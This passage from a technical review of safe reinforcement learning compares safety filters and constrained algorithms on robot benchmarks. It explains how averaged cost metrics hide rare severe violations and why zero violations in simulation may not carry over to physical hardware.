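| Swimmer | 11.41 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Ant | 7.97 | 0.35 | 1.02 | 5.77 | 1.16 |
| Walker | 9.81 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Humanoid | 8.23 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Hopper | 7.35 | 0.88 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| Three-jointed arm | 23.86 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
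| Six-jointed arm | 15.01 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Drone | 1.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Mean | | 0.49 | 0.81 | 1.27 | 0.88 |

How the filters rank depends on the robot. TRPO-SL removed 98% of the cost on the three-jointed arm and 88% on the drone, more than any other method in the table, but it multiplied the cost on the Ant by almost six.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the filter predicts costs. TRPO-SL models the next cost as changing in proportion to the action. This works acceptably for simple robots, but the Ant's legs make the relationship highly nonlinear, so the filter often adjusts an action in the wrong direction.

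The later ranking averages the two filters' results on four suites that feature a simple robot and a complex one, the Ant. Choosing the Ant as the complex robot puts the filters last. Averaging makes their results look even worse, because a ratio can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit. TRPO-SL reduced the cost on five of the nine robots in the table, but its mean ratio of 1.27 makes it look worse than using no safety method.

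Across all 45 suites, the Lagrangian group had the lowest cost on 38, the filters on four and the CPO group on three. TRPO-SL was the filter with the lowest cost in all four cases, three with the drone and one with the three-jointed arm. On 15 suites, TRPO-SL ended with a higher cost than unconstrained TRPO. The later ranking is therefore right for the benchmark as a whole, while the overview is right only for a few simple robots. Small differences between methods mean little because each suite was run with two seeds.

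TRPO-USL never had the lowest cost. Zhang and colleagues trained USL with an off-policy algorithm on other tasks, so this result does not directly contradict theirs, but it shows that the method's success does not automatically carry over to a new base algorithm and new robots.

The Lagrangian methods often kept costs low but performed worse on the task as a result. When the Ant had to push a ball, TRPO-Lagrangian cut the cost from 9.47 to 1.59, but the reward fell from 13.44 to 1.16. But on the Point robot's goal task, TRPO-FAC had a lower cost than TRPO and a slightly higher reward.

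A zero-violation claim also needs the unnormalised cost, because a normalised score can't show whether a method's cost is close to zero. TRPO-USL has a lower normalised score on the three-jointed arm (0.36) than CPO has on the drone (0.61), but its unnormalised cost is higher (8.68 versus 1.02).

GUARD's algorithms all date from 2022 or earlier, so its results don't cover newer methods. In later experiments on other tasks, the CMDP algorithms that Wagner and colleagues tested in 2025 still had violations, while Oh and colleagues' stronger filter had none. The high-penalty SAC policies that Yun and colleagues tested in 2026 also had no violations in lane keeping, without using a filter.

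### The claims side by side

The table separates zeros that the published numbers support from weaker results. "Rounded zero" means an average of 0.0000, which may not be exactly zero.

| Method | What it needs | Phase and filter | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO with ISSA | An exact simulator to query | End of training, filter on | 9 tasks, 6–7.5 million steps, 2 seeds | Rounded zero on 2 tasks; up to 0.3516 on the others |
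| S-3PO | An exact simulator to query | End of training, filter on | The same 9 tasks | Rounded zero on 7 tasks, exact on the 3 with pillars; up to 0.2665 |
| S-3PO | Only the trained policy | After training, filter off | 10,000 steps per policy | Rounded zero on 4 tasks; up to 0.3437 |
| SCPO | No model of the dynamics | After training, no filter | 14 tasks, 6–30 million steps, 2 seeds | Near-zero, from 0.0040 to 0.2589 |
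| ASCPO | No model; a positive minimum variance | Any policy that meets the constraint, no filter | Theorem | A bound that holds with a chosen probability below 1 |
| USL in SafeRL-Kit | A learned estimate of future cost | After training, correction layer on | 6 tasks, 0.1–1 million steps | Learning curves compared with a line at zero |
| Seven safe methods in GUARD | No model of the dynamics | After training, filter on for two methods | 45 suites, 6–30 million steps, 2 seeds | One rounded zero in 315 results |

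### How much a simulated zero can establish

Sun and colleagues have the best case for treating a zero in simulation as informative. On their nine tasks, none of the constrained methods without a filter reached zero, although all of them had a limit of zero, so zero was hard to reach. S-3PO also earned a reward of 2.20 on the Ant task, compared with 2.64 for TRPO, so it didn't reach zero cost by standing still.

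They also prove that if a policy trained with the filter starts from a safe state and never needs correction, the robot will follow the same safe path when deployed without the filter, because it was already carrying out exactly the actions that the policy proposed. A record of zero violations and zero corrections is thus evidence about the policy itself. This answers the objection that a policy with zero violations may be relying on its filter, as the drone policy of Yun and colleagues did.

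The proof requires zero corrections along the whole path, and most of the trained policies do not meet this condition. With eight hazards, the filter corrected 3.4% of the Point robot's steps, or two or three per 70-step episode. Turning the filter off raised the cost from 0.0000 to 0.1710. The Ant came closest to meeting the condition, with one correction in 10,000 steps, and its cost stayed at zero. These two cases fit the theory well and suggest that the number of corrections should be reported with every zero-cost result obtained using a filter.

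Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence holds only if every path the policy can produce meets the condition. If the imaginary cost is zero only on average, the paths with and without the filter can diverge after the first correction. Their convergence theorem gives a guarantee in expectation, and they leave connecting the two results to future work.

When the filter makes its predictions with the same simulator that moves the robot, those predictions can't be wrong about the physics. Zero violations in this setting show that the method can work when the model is perfect. The violations on the Walker and in the crowded pillar tasks are stronger evidence against the method than the zeros are for it, because they occurred even with a perfect model.

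## How averages conceal rare and severe violations

Suppose a researcher tests a policy on 100 episodes with a cost budget of 25. The policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its average episodic cost is 10, well within the budget, although one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use this example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* to argue that researchers should also measure the worst episodes.

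### The worst tenth of episodes

Their measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average cost of the worst stated fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. If $F^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes do not exceed, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

To estimate it for $\alpha=0.1$ from 100 test episodes, Tetteh and Fleming sort the costs from the lowest, $C_{(1)}$, to the highest, $C_{(100)}$, and average the last ten:

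$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_{0.1}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100}C_{(i)}.$$

In the example, this gives 100. They call a policy tail-safe if the result is within the budget, so this policy is safe on average but not tail-safe.

Costs are never negative, so the total cost of the ten worst episodes cannot exceed the total for all 100. The worst-10% average is therefore at most ten times the overall average, and a policy whose average cost exactly meets a budget of 25 could have a worst-10% average of up to 250.

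### Five algorithms on three navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which the Point robot drives to goals or presses buttons among hazards. They ran each final policy for 100 new episodes with deterministic actions and a budget of 25, then averaged the results over training runs.

| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst-10% cost | Multiple of budget |
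|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, easier | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| Goal, easier | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| Goal, easier | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| Goal, easier | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| Goal, easier | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| Goal, harder | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| Goal, harder | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
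| Buttons | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| Buttons | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

None of the nine policies is tail-safe, but only CPO fits the paper's title, because its mean cost of 19 is within the budget while its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. The other eight policies exceed the budget on average, so an ordinary results table would have shown that they were unsafe, but not how bad their worst episodes were. On the easier goal task, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian have similar mean costs, but PPO-Lagrangian's worst-10% cost is about twice as high.

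PointPush1, a box-pushing task, gives clearer cases of a safe average with an unsafe tail. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a worst-10% cost of 76. OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted to penalise predicted tail cost, had a mean of 20 and a worst-10% cost of 204. The worst-10% cost can be at most ten times the mean, and OQ-SAC reached that limit, apart from rounding. Nearly all of its cost therefore came from ten episodes in each hundred, and the other 90 had a combined cost of at most about 15.

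### Attempts to control the tail

Tetteh and Fleming then tested whether stronger constraints would bring the tail within the budget. They tried four approaches:

- Feasibility gating maximises reward only in states from which the agent is predicted to stay safe, and minimises predicted violations elsewhere.
- Budget as state tells the agent what fraction of its budget is left and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is spent.
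- A tail-driven Lagrangian adjusts the penalty on cost according to the worst recent episodes instead of the average.
- A quantile critic predicts the distribution of future cost for each action and penalises the upper part of it.

They made 38 training runs, each with a different configuration and a single seed. On the easier goal task, they measured 17 policies in the standard test, including one trained without constraints, and none was tail-safe. As the penalty on cost increased, the return fell towards zero while the worst-10% cost stayed above about 130. They suggest this may be because the hazards lie where the robot has to go. Separate plots of OQ-SAC's navigation episodes show that the highest-cost episodes accumulated cost over long stretches, which would happen if the robot lingered in a hazard.

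Results were much better on the locomotion tasks with speed limits. OQ-SAC had a worst-10% cost of 0 on HalfCheetah, 1.0 on Hopper and 0.9 on Ant, and was tail-safe with every seed on all three. On Walker2d it was tail-safe with four of five seeds.

A version of OQ-SAC that penalised the average predicted cost was also tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, so these tasks did not require a method that targets the tail. WCSAC did target the tail, by training against its own prediction of the worst 10%, but it was not tail-safe on Hopper, where its actual worst-10% cost was 179.8.

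Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a tail is controllable when a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On Walker2d, 99.5% of OQ-SAC's episodes were within the budget, with a median return of 2,962. On the button task, only 7% of test episodes were safe and had a high return. They present this as an association because at least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task, and none did on any navigation task.

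Most of their results use three seeds, and each estimate of the tail averages only ten episodes. Suppose each episode has a 1% chance of a cost of 1,000 and otherwise has a cost of 0. The policy's true worst-10% average is 100. A test of 100 episodes has about a 37% chance of containing no bad episode, which gives an estimate of 0, and about a 26% chance of containing two or more, which gives an estimate of at least 200. Noise of this kind is unlikely to explain differences as large as those between navigation and locomotion, but it could explain small differences between methods.

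### How often and by how much

A low average can come from violations that are rare or from violations that are small. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two. They studied agents that adapt to an unfamiliar task by reading a record of their own earlier episodes, without any change to the network's weights. If $C$ is the episodic cost and $d$ the budget, the average excess over the budget, with episodes inside the budget counted as zero, is the product of two factors:

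$$\text{average excess}=\Pr(C>d)\times\mathbb{E}[C-d\mid C>d].$$

The first factor is the violation rate, and the second is the average size of a violation. In the opening example, 10% of episodes exceed the budget by 75, so the average excess is 7.5. A policy that exceeds the budget by 25 in 30% of episodes has the same average excess.

Kwon and colleagues compared a method called Safe AD with their own variant, A-Lag, which adds a penalty on predicted cost and adjusts the penalty after every episode.

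| Task | Method | Violation rate | Average size of a violation | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | A-Lag | 0.184 | about 12 | about 2.2 |
| Ant | Safe AD | 0.356 | about 6 | about 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 0.158 | about 13 | about 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 0.123 | about 20 | about 2.5 |

On the Ant task, A-Lag went over budget about half as often as Safe AD, but by about twice as much each time. The average excess was therefore about the same for both methods, which would make them look equally safe, even though the violation rates alone would make A-Lag look much safer.

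The adjustable penalty contributed to this pattern. With the penalty switched off, A-Lag's violation rate on Ant was 0.210 and its average excess was 1.56, so a typical violation was about 7. Switching the penalty on made violations less frequent but larger, and the average excess rose to 2.23.

On HalfCheetah, A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD but went over budget more often. Kwon and colleagues conclude that researchers should report both the violation rate and the excess. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) defines two similar measures, violation rate and violation magnitude, with magnitude being the average excess among violating episodes only.

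A test by Tetteh and Fleming shows how far frequency and size can diverge. They trained OQ-SAC on the easier goal task with different numbers of hazards, using one seed for each:

| Hazards | Episodes within budget | Worst-10% cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40.9 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 94% | 116.2 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 62% | 82.3 | 27.3 |
| 8 | 34% | 176.9 | 26.8 |
| 16 | 63% | 397.2 | 6.8 |

The policy trained with two hazards had the highest share of episodes within the budget, but the six episodes that exceeded it must have had an average cost of at least 177. With 16 hazards, the policy stayed within the budget almost twice as often as with eight, but its worst-10% cost was more than twice as high.

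### Catastrophe rates

Another way to account for the size of violations is to count only severe episodes. In a study of rewards from the image model CLIP, Tetteh and Fleming define the catastrophe rate as the share of episodes with a cost above four times the budget. With a budget of 25, the threshold is 100.

In MetaDrive's hardest setting, PPO-Lagrangian went over budget in 39.2% of episodes and had a catastrophe rate of 31.6%, so about four in five of its over-budget episodes were catastrophes. Adding CLIP rewards lowered these rates to 26.0% and 19.4%. In the easiest setting, however, adding CLIP rewards more than doubled the catastrophe rate, from 14.0% to 32.7%.

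Two agents can also have similar violation rates but different catastrophe rates. On the FormulaOne track, the CLIP version and a PPO-Lagrangian baseline with matched settings had violation rates of 18.0% and 17.5%, but catastrophe rates of 8.0% and 2.5%. The difference in catastrophe rates is weak evidence because the baseline was tested on only 40 episodes, so its 2.5% is a single episode. The CLIP version looked safer than another PPO-Lagrangian baseline, which had different settings and a catastrophe rate of 18.3%. Tetteh and Fleming therefore draw no conclusion about safety from this track.

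Any fixed threshold also creates a sharp boundary. The policy in the opening example has a catastrophe rate of zero because its ten bad episodes each have a cost of exactly 100. If each had a cost of 101, the rate would be 10%.

### Averaging over seeds, tasks and time

Results tables usually report averages over training seeds, which can hide a policy that failed. In the locomotion tests by Tetteh and Fleming, PPO-Lagrangian's worst-10% cost averaged 15 on Ant and 18 on Hopper. Both figures are within the budget of 25, but on each task at least one of the three policies exceeded it. Tetteh and Fleming therefore call a method safe on a task only if every seed is tail-safe.

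Sometimes an average over seeds describes none of the policies. Wagner and colleagues report that TRPO-Lagrangian completed 0.6 ± 0.5 of its Hopper episodes without any cost (mean and standard deviation over five seeds). Those figures fit three policies that were safe in every episode and two that were safe in none.

A standard deviation much larger than the mean is another warning sign. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists a cost of 65.84 ± 195.76 for P3O on the harder goal task. Costs can't be negative, so the results can't be spread evenly around the mean. One result in ten at about 650 and the rest at zero would give roughly these figures.

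Averaging over tasks can also hide violations. Ji and colleagues summarise algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium with data from 40 navigation tasks and six speed-limit tasks, and express each cost relative to the limit. Suppose an algorithm's cost is half the limit on every navigation task and four times the limit on every speed-limit task. Its average cost over the 46 tasks is 0.96 times the limit, which is just within it.

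Training curves also average over time. OmniSafe logs the mean cost of the last 100 completed episodes, and Wagner and colleagues use the last 50. With a window of 100, one episode with a cost of 1,000 raises the curve by only 10. If the curve also averages five seeds and the other four have no such episode, it rises by 2, which would be hard to see on a graph with a budget line at 25.

The shaded band around a curve may not reveal rare, severe violations. Kwon and colleagues draw bands of two standard errors, which indicate how precisely they know the average. These bands narrow as a test includes more episodes, even if the worst episodes remain just as bad.

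### Clipped costs and shortened episodes

Software can also change the tail of the cost distribution before anyone calculates an average. In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe how termination rules and cost clipping give many episodes the same cost, either zero or a value at the threshold. Clipping replaces every value above a limit with the limit itself.

These clusters cause problems for methods that estimate rare events by fitting a smooth curve to the highest observed costs and extending it. If the software ends every episode when its cost reaches 25, the highest observed costs are all 25 and don't show how much worse an episode could have become.

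Ji, Zhou and colleagues note that some of their reported costs are exactly 25.00 because some of their algorithms stop an episode once its cost passes a limit. Under this rule, a mean of 25.00 means that essentially every episode reached the limit, although it looks like the result of a policy that just meets its budget. The average over the worst 10% of episodes is also 25, so the policy counts as tail-safe too.

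SteinGate, the method that Chemingui and colleagues propose, avoids fitting a curve to rare events. It first converts each episodic cost $C$ to a number between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde C=\min\{C/d,\,1\}.$$

It then compares recent episodes with a reference distribution that describes acceptable behaviour:

$$p_{\text{ref}}=a_0\,\delta_0+a_1\,\delta_1+(1-a_0-a_1)\,p_{\text{int}}.$$

Here $a_0$ is the share of episodes that should have zero cost, $a_1$ is the acceptable share at or above the budget, and $p_{\text{int}}$ describes the costs in between. The symbols $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$ mark clusters at exactly 0 and 1. The software calculates a penalty if too few episodes have zero cost, too many are at the budget, or the costs in between don't match $p_{\text{int}}$. If this penalty is small enough, the next update improves the reward. Otherwise, it only reduces cost.

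The conversion handles the clusters but removes information about severity. With a budget of 25, episodes with costs of 26 and 1,000 both become 1. Chemingui and colleagues chose this because they treat every breach of the budget as equally catastrophic. Clipping preserves exact zeros, so it cannot turn an unsafe episode into a zero-cost one.

Their main results use "tail feasibility", the share of episodes within the budget during the last 20% of training. "Tail" therefore refers to the end of training, not to the worst episodes. On the easier goal task, tail feasibility was 0.987 for SteinGate and 0.258 for CPO. Neither figure measures how large the remaining violations were.

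Their other measure, feasible return, averages return over only the episodes that stayed within the budget. CPO scored 19.21 and SteinGate 9.77, but CPO's score leaves out about three-quarters of its episodes. If all excluded episodes counted as zero, CPO would score about 5.0 and SteinGate about 9.6.

### Low cost from doing little

A policy can also have a low average cost because it hardly attempts the task. Wagner and colleagues trained 11 methods on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of zero for every method that needed one. They measured safety probability, the share of episodes with no cost at all. Three of the methods gave these results on the harder goal task with the Point robot:

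| Method | Safety probability | Mean cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 0.88 | 8.7 | −2.5 |
| CPO | 0.86 | 9.3 | −1.5 |
| SB-TRPO | 0.68 | 18 | 2.4 |

C-TRPO and CPO look safest, though neither was completely safe, and their negative returns show that they made no useful progress towards the goals. SB-TRPO, Wagner and colleagues' own method, made some progress but was unsafe in about a third of its episodes. About one in seven of CPO's episodes had some cost. The average cost in those episodes was roughly 66, compared with 56 in the equivalent SB-TRPO episodes.

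Wagner and colleagues try to combine safety and progress in a single measure, safe reward, which averages the return over all episodes but counts every unsafe episode as zero. This works when returns are positive, but when they are negative, an unsafe episode raises the score because zero is higher than the return it replaces. CPO's safe reward on this task was −1.3, slightly higher than its ordinary return.

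On the FormulaOne track, where no policy completed a stage, Tetteh and Fleming found a correlation of 0.978 between mean cost and distance travelled across six groups of policies. Much of this correlation came from two groups that ignored the cost or used different settings. The other four groups travelled similar distances, but their costs varied by a factor of 2.5, so distance did not explain all of the variation in cost.

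The same concern applies to the improvement on MetaDrive's hardest setting. With CLIP rewards, 28.6% of episodes had no cost but made little progress (a return below 20), compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. This 23.4-percentage-point increase is larger than the 13.2-point fall in the violation rate. Less active driving could therefore account for much of the improvement, although the average return also rose.

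Reporting the share of episodes that finish the task with zero cost would prevent an idle policy from scoring well. For a similar purpose, ManiGuard has a separate category for runs in which the robot touched nothing relevant.

### Whether a zero has a tail

If no episode a policy can produce has any cost, then the mean, CVaR and maximum cost are all zero, and the average hides nothing. A proved guarantee establishes this when its assumptions hold, but a test observes only a sample of the possible episodes.

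By the $3/n$ rule, a policy with no unsafe episodes in 1,000 could still have a true unsafe-episode rate of about 0.3%. In the worst case, all 1,000 steps of each unsafe episode would be unsafe, and the true mean cost could be as high as 3 and the true worst-10% cost as high as 30. So 1,000 episodes without a violation do not quite establish that a policy is tail-safe for a budget of 25, unless something limits the cost of an episode. With only 100 violation-free episodes, the true worst-10% cost could be as high as about 300.

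The reply also does not defend methods that report near-zero costs. SCPO's lowest average cost, 0.0040 per episode, could come from isolated unsafe steps or from a single episode in 250,000 with 1,000 unsafe steps. A test of ordinary length would almost certainly miss such an episode.

### The maximum and the full distribution

CVaR is itself an average, so it can hide differences among the worst episodes. The table compares three hypothetical policies, each tested on 100 episodes with a budget of 25.

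| Costs in 100 episodes | Mean | Worst-10% cost | Episodes with any cost | Episodes above 100 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in every episode | 10 | 10 | 100% | 0% | 10 |
| 100 in ten episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 100 | 10% | 0% | 100 |
| 1,000 in one episode, otherwise 0 | 10 | 100 | 1% | 1% | 1,000 |

CVaR separates the first policy from the other two, but gives the same result for a policy with ten moderately bad episodes as for one with a single disastrous episode. Tail safety has the same weakness. A policy with one episode at a cost of 250 and 99 episodes at zero cost has a worst-10% average of exactly 25, so it is tail-safe.

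Choosing a smaller fraction reduces the problem. With 100 episodes, the worst 1% is a single episode, so its average is the maximum. Averaging over ten episodes in the worst 1% requires 1,000 test episodes.

The maximum is the simplest check on a claim of zero, because it is zero only if the test recorded no violation. It also shows the worst recorded outcome. But it depends on one episode and cannot fall as a test gets longer, so comparing a maximum from 100 episodes with one from 10,000 would be unfair to the policy with the longer test.

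A severity distribution avoids reliance on a single number. For $n$ test episodes with costs $C_1,\dots,C_n$, researchers can plot the share that exceeds each level $x$:

$$\hat S(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{C_i>x\}.$$

The curve's height at $x=0$ is the share of episodes with any violation, its height at the budget $d$ is the violation rate, and its height at $4d$ is the catastrophe rate. The curve reaches zero at the maximum episode cost, and the area under it is the mean episode cost. The violation-depth profile of Milosevic and colleagues is similar, but it also depends on when costs occur.

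Tetteh and Fleming plotted the costs of 200 episodes for each of two SAC-Lagrangian policies. On HalfCheetah, the costs formed separate low and high clusters, and 85 episodes cost more than ten times the budget. On the button task, the costs were more spread out, and only six episodes exceeded that level. An engineer would probably look for what puts some HalfCheetah episodes in the high-cost cluster, but study the button task's six extreme episodes one by one.

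With indicator costs, even the full curve mostly shows how long a robot was unsafe. To show how hard it hit something or how far it entered a hazard, researchers would have to record those quantities at every step and plot each episode's largest value in the same way.

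## Why zero violations in simulation may not hold on hardware

A safety filter is only as reliable as its predictions. The filter in S-3PO made perfect predictions because it queried the same simulator that moved the robot. On a physical robot, the filter would have to use noisy sensors and an approximate model, and the motors would respond late. Researchers call the difference between a simulator and the physical system the sim-to-real gap.

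### From sensor to motor

Suppose a mobile robot is driving towards a shelf and its policy's next action is to keep going. The filter needs the robot's position and speed to check whether that action is safe. A simulator can supply both exactly, but a physical robot has to estimate them. If the estimate puts the shelf 5 cm too far away, the filter may let the robot come 5 cm too close.

The filter then predicts where the action will take the robot. A heavier load, worn tyres or a wet floor can make the robot travel further than the model predicts.

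The state estimate is out of date by the time the command takes effect, because sensing, computing and communication take time and the motors need a moment to build up force. At 2 metres per second, a total delay of 0.1 seconds puts the robot 20 cm past the position for which the filter chose the action. The motors then typically hold the command until the next one arrives, so with a control interval of 0.05 seconds, the robot travels another 10 cm before the filter can intervene again.

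Finally, motors have limits. If stopping in time would take more force than they can produce, the filter has no safe action to choose.

A simulation can leave out most of these problems. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) explicitly assumes that the filter has the exact position of every obstacle and the drone's own position and velocity, and that the drone's inner controllers deliver the commanded acceleration almost at once. The simulation tested acceleration limits, but it recomputed the command several times within each 0.01-second step, so it did not test the effect of holding a command.

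### How a small model error accumulates

Many safety filters for discrete-time systems allow an action only if the predicted next value of the barrier function $h$ is at least $(1-g)$ times its current value, with $g$ between 0 and 1. If $h$ is the distance to the edge of the safe set and $g$ is 0.1, each step can reduce that distance by at most a tenth. With perfect predictions, $h$ never becomes negative.

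Now suppose that the prediction can be too optimistic by up to $e$. The filter then guarantees only

$$h_{t+1}\ge(1-g)\,h_t-e.$$

Adding $e/g$ to both sides gives

$$h_{t+1}+\frac{e}{g}\ \ge\ (1-g)\left(h_t+\frac{e}{g}\right),$$

and applying this $n$ times gives

$$h_n\ \ge\ -\frac{e}{g}+(1-g)^n\left(h_0+\frac{e}{g}\right).$$

The last term shrinks towards zero, so $h$ can fall towards $-e/g$. With an error of 1 cm and $g=0.1$, that limit is 10 cm inside the unsafe region. A robot that starts exactly at the edge can be 1 cm inside after one step, 1.9 cm after two and about 6.5 cm after ten. The fall levels off because a robot 10 cm inside has to recover a tenth of that depth in each step, which cancels the 1 cm error.

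This is the worst case, in which the model errs by the full amount in the unsafe direction at every step. A systematic error, such as underestimating the robot's load, could come close to it, while random errors would partly cancel. Raising $g$ to 0.5 reduces the depth to 2 cm, but it also lets the robot cover half the remaining distance in one step, which requires stronger brakes.

If the robot instead moves exactly as commanded but its sensor overestimates the distance by a constant 5 cm, the filter keeps the measured distance nonnegative, so the true distance never falls below −5 cm, whatever the value of $g$.

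### What a margin costs

Engineers can compensate for model error by making the filter stricter:

$$\hat h_{t+1}\ge(1-g)\,h_t+e,$$

where $\hat h_{t+1}$ is the predicted value. Even if the prediction is too optimistic by the full $e$, the true value is still at least $(1-g)h_t$. A robot that starts safe therefore stays safe, provided that the error never exceeds $e$ and that some available action always meets the condition.

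Allowing for model error reduces the space a robot can use. If the model turns out to be exact, the robot can hold its position only where $h\ge(1-g)h+e$, which means $h\ge e/g$. In the example, it has to stay at least 10 cm from the edge, so a robot 50 cm wide would need a passage at least 70 cm wide to stop inside it. Doubling the assumed error doubles the required distance from the edge.

Choosing $e$ is difficult when disturbances are usually small but occasionally large. In *LEAP-CBF*, Yu and Fan (2026) simulated an object that had to stay on one side of a boundary while varying forces pushed it. Filters designed for a fixed maximum force allowed collisions when short peaks exceeded that maximum. Raising the assumed maximum made the filters safer but also made them intervene more.

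LEAP-CBF instead assumes a limit on the total disturbance over time. It calculates the smallest total disturbance that would cause a failure while a fixed fallback controller is running. If this total is at least $D$, no series of disturbances that adds up to less than $D$ can cause a failure, however strong the individual disturbances are. In the same simulation, LEAP-CBF matched the observed safety of the most cautious fixed-maximum filters while intervening less.

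This guarantee suits brief gusts better than a steady wind, because a steady wind's total effort eventually exceeds any budget. It also applies to the exact least effort, but So and colleagues approximate that value with a neural network.

### A car that brakes late and weakly

For a car, the same kinds of mismatch can add metres. At speed $v$, with a delay $\tau$ before braking and a deceleration $a$, the distance needed to stop is

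$$v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Suppose a filter is designed for no extra delay and braking at 8 m/s². At 15 m/s, its calculated stopping distance is 14.1 metres, and it starts braking when an obstacle is exactly that far away. An extra delay of 0.1 seconds adds 1.5 metres to the stopping distance, and braking at only 6 m/s² adds about 4.7 metres.

| Difference from the model | Distance needed | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
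|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 m | 0 |
| 0.1 s extra delay | 15.6 m | 4.9 m/s |
| Braking at 6 m/s² | 18.8 m | 7.5 m/s |
| Both | 20.3 m | 8.6 m/s |

With both errors, the car reaches the obstacle at more than half its original speed, even though the filter works as designed. A simulation with the assumed brakes would record no collision.

A margin of 6.2 metres would prevent this crash. But if the driver's view or the sensors' range is only 14.1 metres, the car would have to slow to about 12.4 metres per second to stop in time. The required margin grows with speed. At 30 metres per second, the delay adds 3 metres and the weaker brakes add almost 19.

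### A filter with a learned model

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, built an error margin into a filter that learns its model from data. They describe the state by a longer list of numbers, $z$, which contains the original state and 32 nonlinear functions of it. The aim of this Koopman method is to make complicated motion approximately linear:

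$$z_{t+1}\approx Az_t+Bu_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the action and the matrices $A$ and $B$ come from fitting 10,000 random transitions. The barrier is also linear in $z$, so the software can quickly find the admissible action closest to the one that the policy proposed.

For the margin, they used 2,000 further transitions and measured how far each prediction was off in the direction that matters for the barrier. They set the margin at the 95th percentile of these errors. They then trained SAC with the filter on, using $g=0.9$ and three seeds, entirely in simulation. In one task, a quadrotor had to follow a path without dropping below a minimum altitude:

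| Method | Unsafe steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 12.55% | 195.8 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1.5% | 194.3 |
| SAC with a penalty | 0.7% | 192.7 |
| SAC with the Koopman filter | 0.40% | 170.6 |

The filter cut violations by almost 97% but did not eliminate them. It also had the lowest return in this comparison. A simple penalty achieved nearly the same violation rate and reduced performance much less.

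One reason for the remaining violations could be that the quadrotor sometimes could not produce the thrust that the filter required. During aggressive manoeuvres, no action within the actuator limits satisfied the condition. To avoid a software failure in such cases, the filter includes a slack variable $\xi$, which lets it miss the condition at a high penalty. The guarantee then weakens to

$$h_{t+1}\ge(1-g)\,h_t-\xi.$$

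Slack has the same effect as a model error of size $\xi$. Since $\xi$ has no fixed maximum, there is no fixed limit on how deep a violation can be. Kushwaha and Biron recommend reporting how often a filter uses slack, and how much, separately from its violations.

The margin was set at the 95th percentile of the calibration errors, so about 5% of them exceeded it. At that rate, a 1,000-step episode would contain about 50 steps with errors larger than the margin, though these matter only near the edge of the safe set. The rate could be higher after training, because the calibration data came from random actions and a trained policy visits different states.

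Guaranteeing a whole episode takes far more data than guaranteeing a single step. For 1,000 steps, two constraints and a total failure probability of 2%, Kushwaha and Biron calculate that each check can have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing. Their 2,000 calibration transitions are too few to establish such a small probability, and they estimate that they would need about 100,000.

The paper reports zero violations on two tasks in which a cart balances a pole while staying within 0.2 metres of the centre, but its numbers are inconsistent. It defines $h$ as the distance to a limit, which cannot exceed 0.4 metres while the cart is within both limits, yet it reports a lowest $h$ of 1.94 on the balancing task. The filtered method also has the same average cost on that task as ordinary SAC, 9.6, although SAC was unsafe on 23% of steps. The software may have checked the filtered method against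 a much looser limit, so these zeros are weak evidence until someone resolves the discrepancy.

The filter failed on Walker and HalfCheetah, two legged robots with speed limits. It reduced unsafe steps from 77.8% to 37.0% on Walker, where SAC-Lagrangian reached 3.3%, and from 97.9% to 82.8% on HalfCheetah. Each contact with the ground changes the robot's speed abruptly, and a linear model predicts these changes badly. The resulting margins were 0.698 for Walker and 1.782 for HalfCheetah, compared with 0.0013 for the quadrotor.

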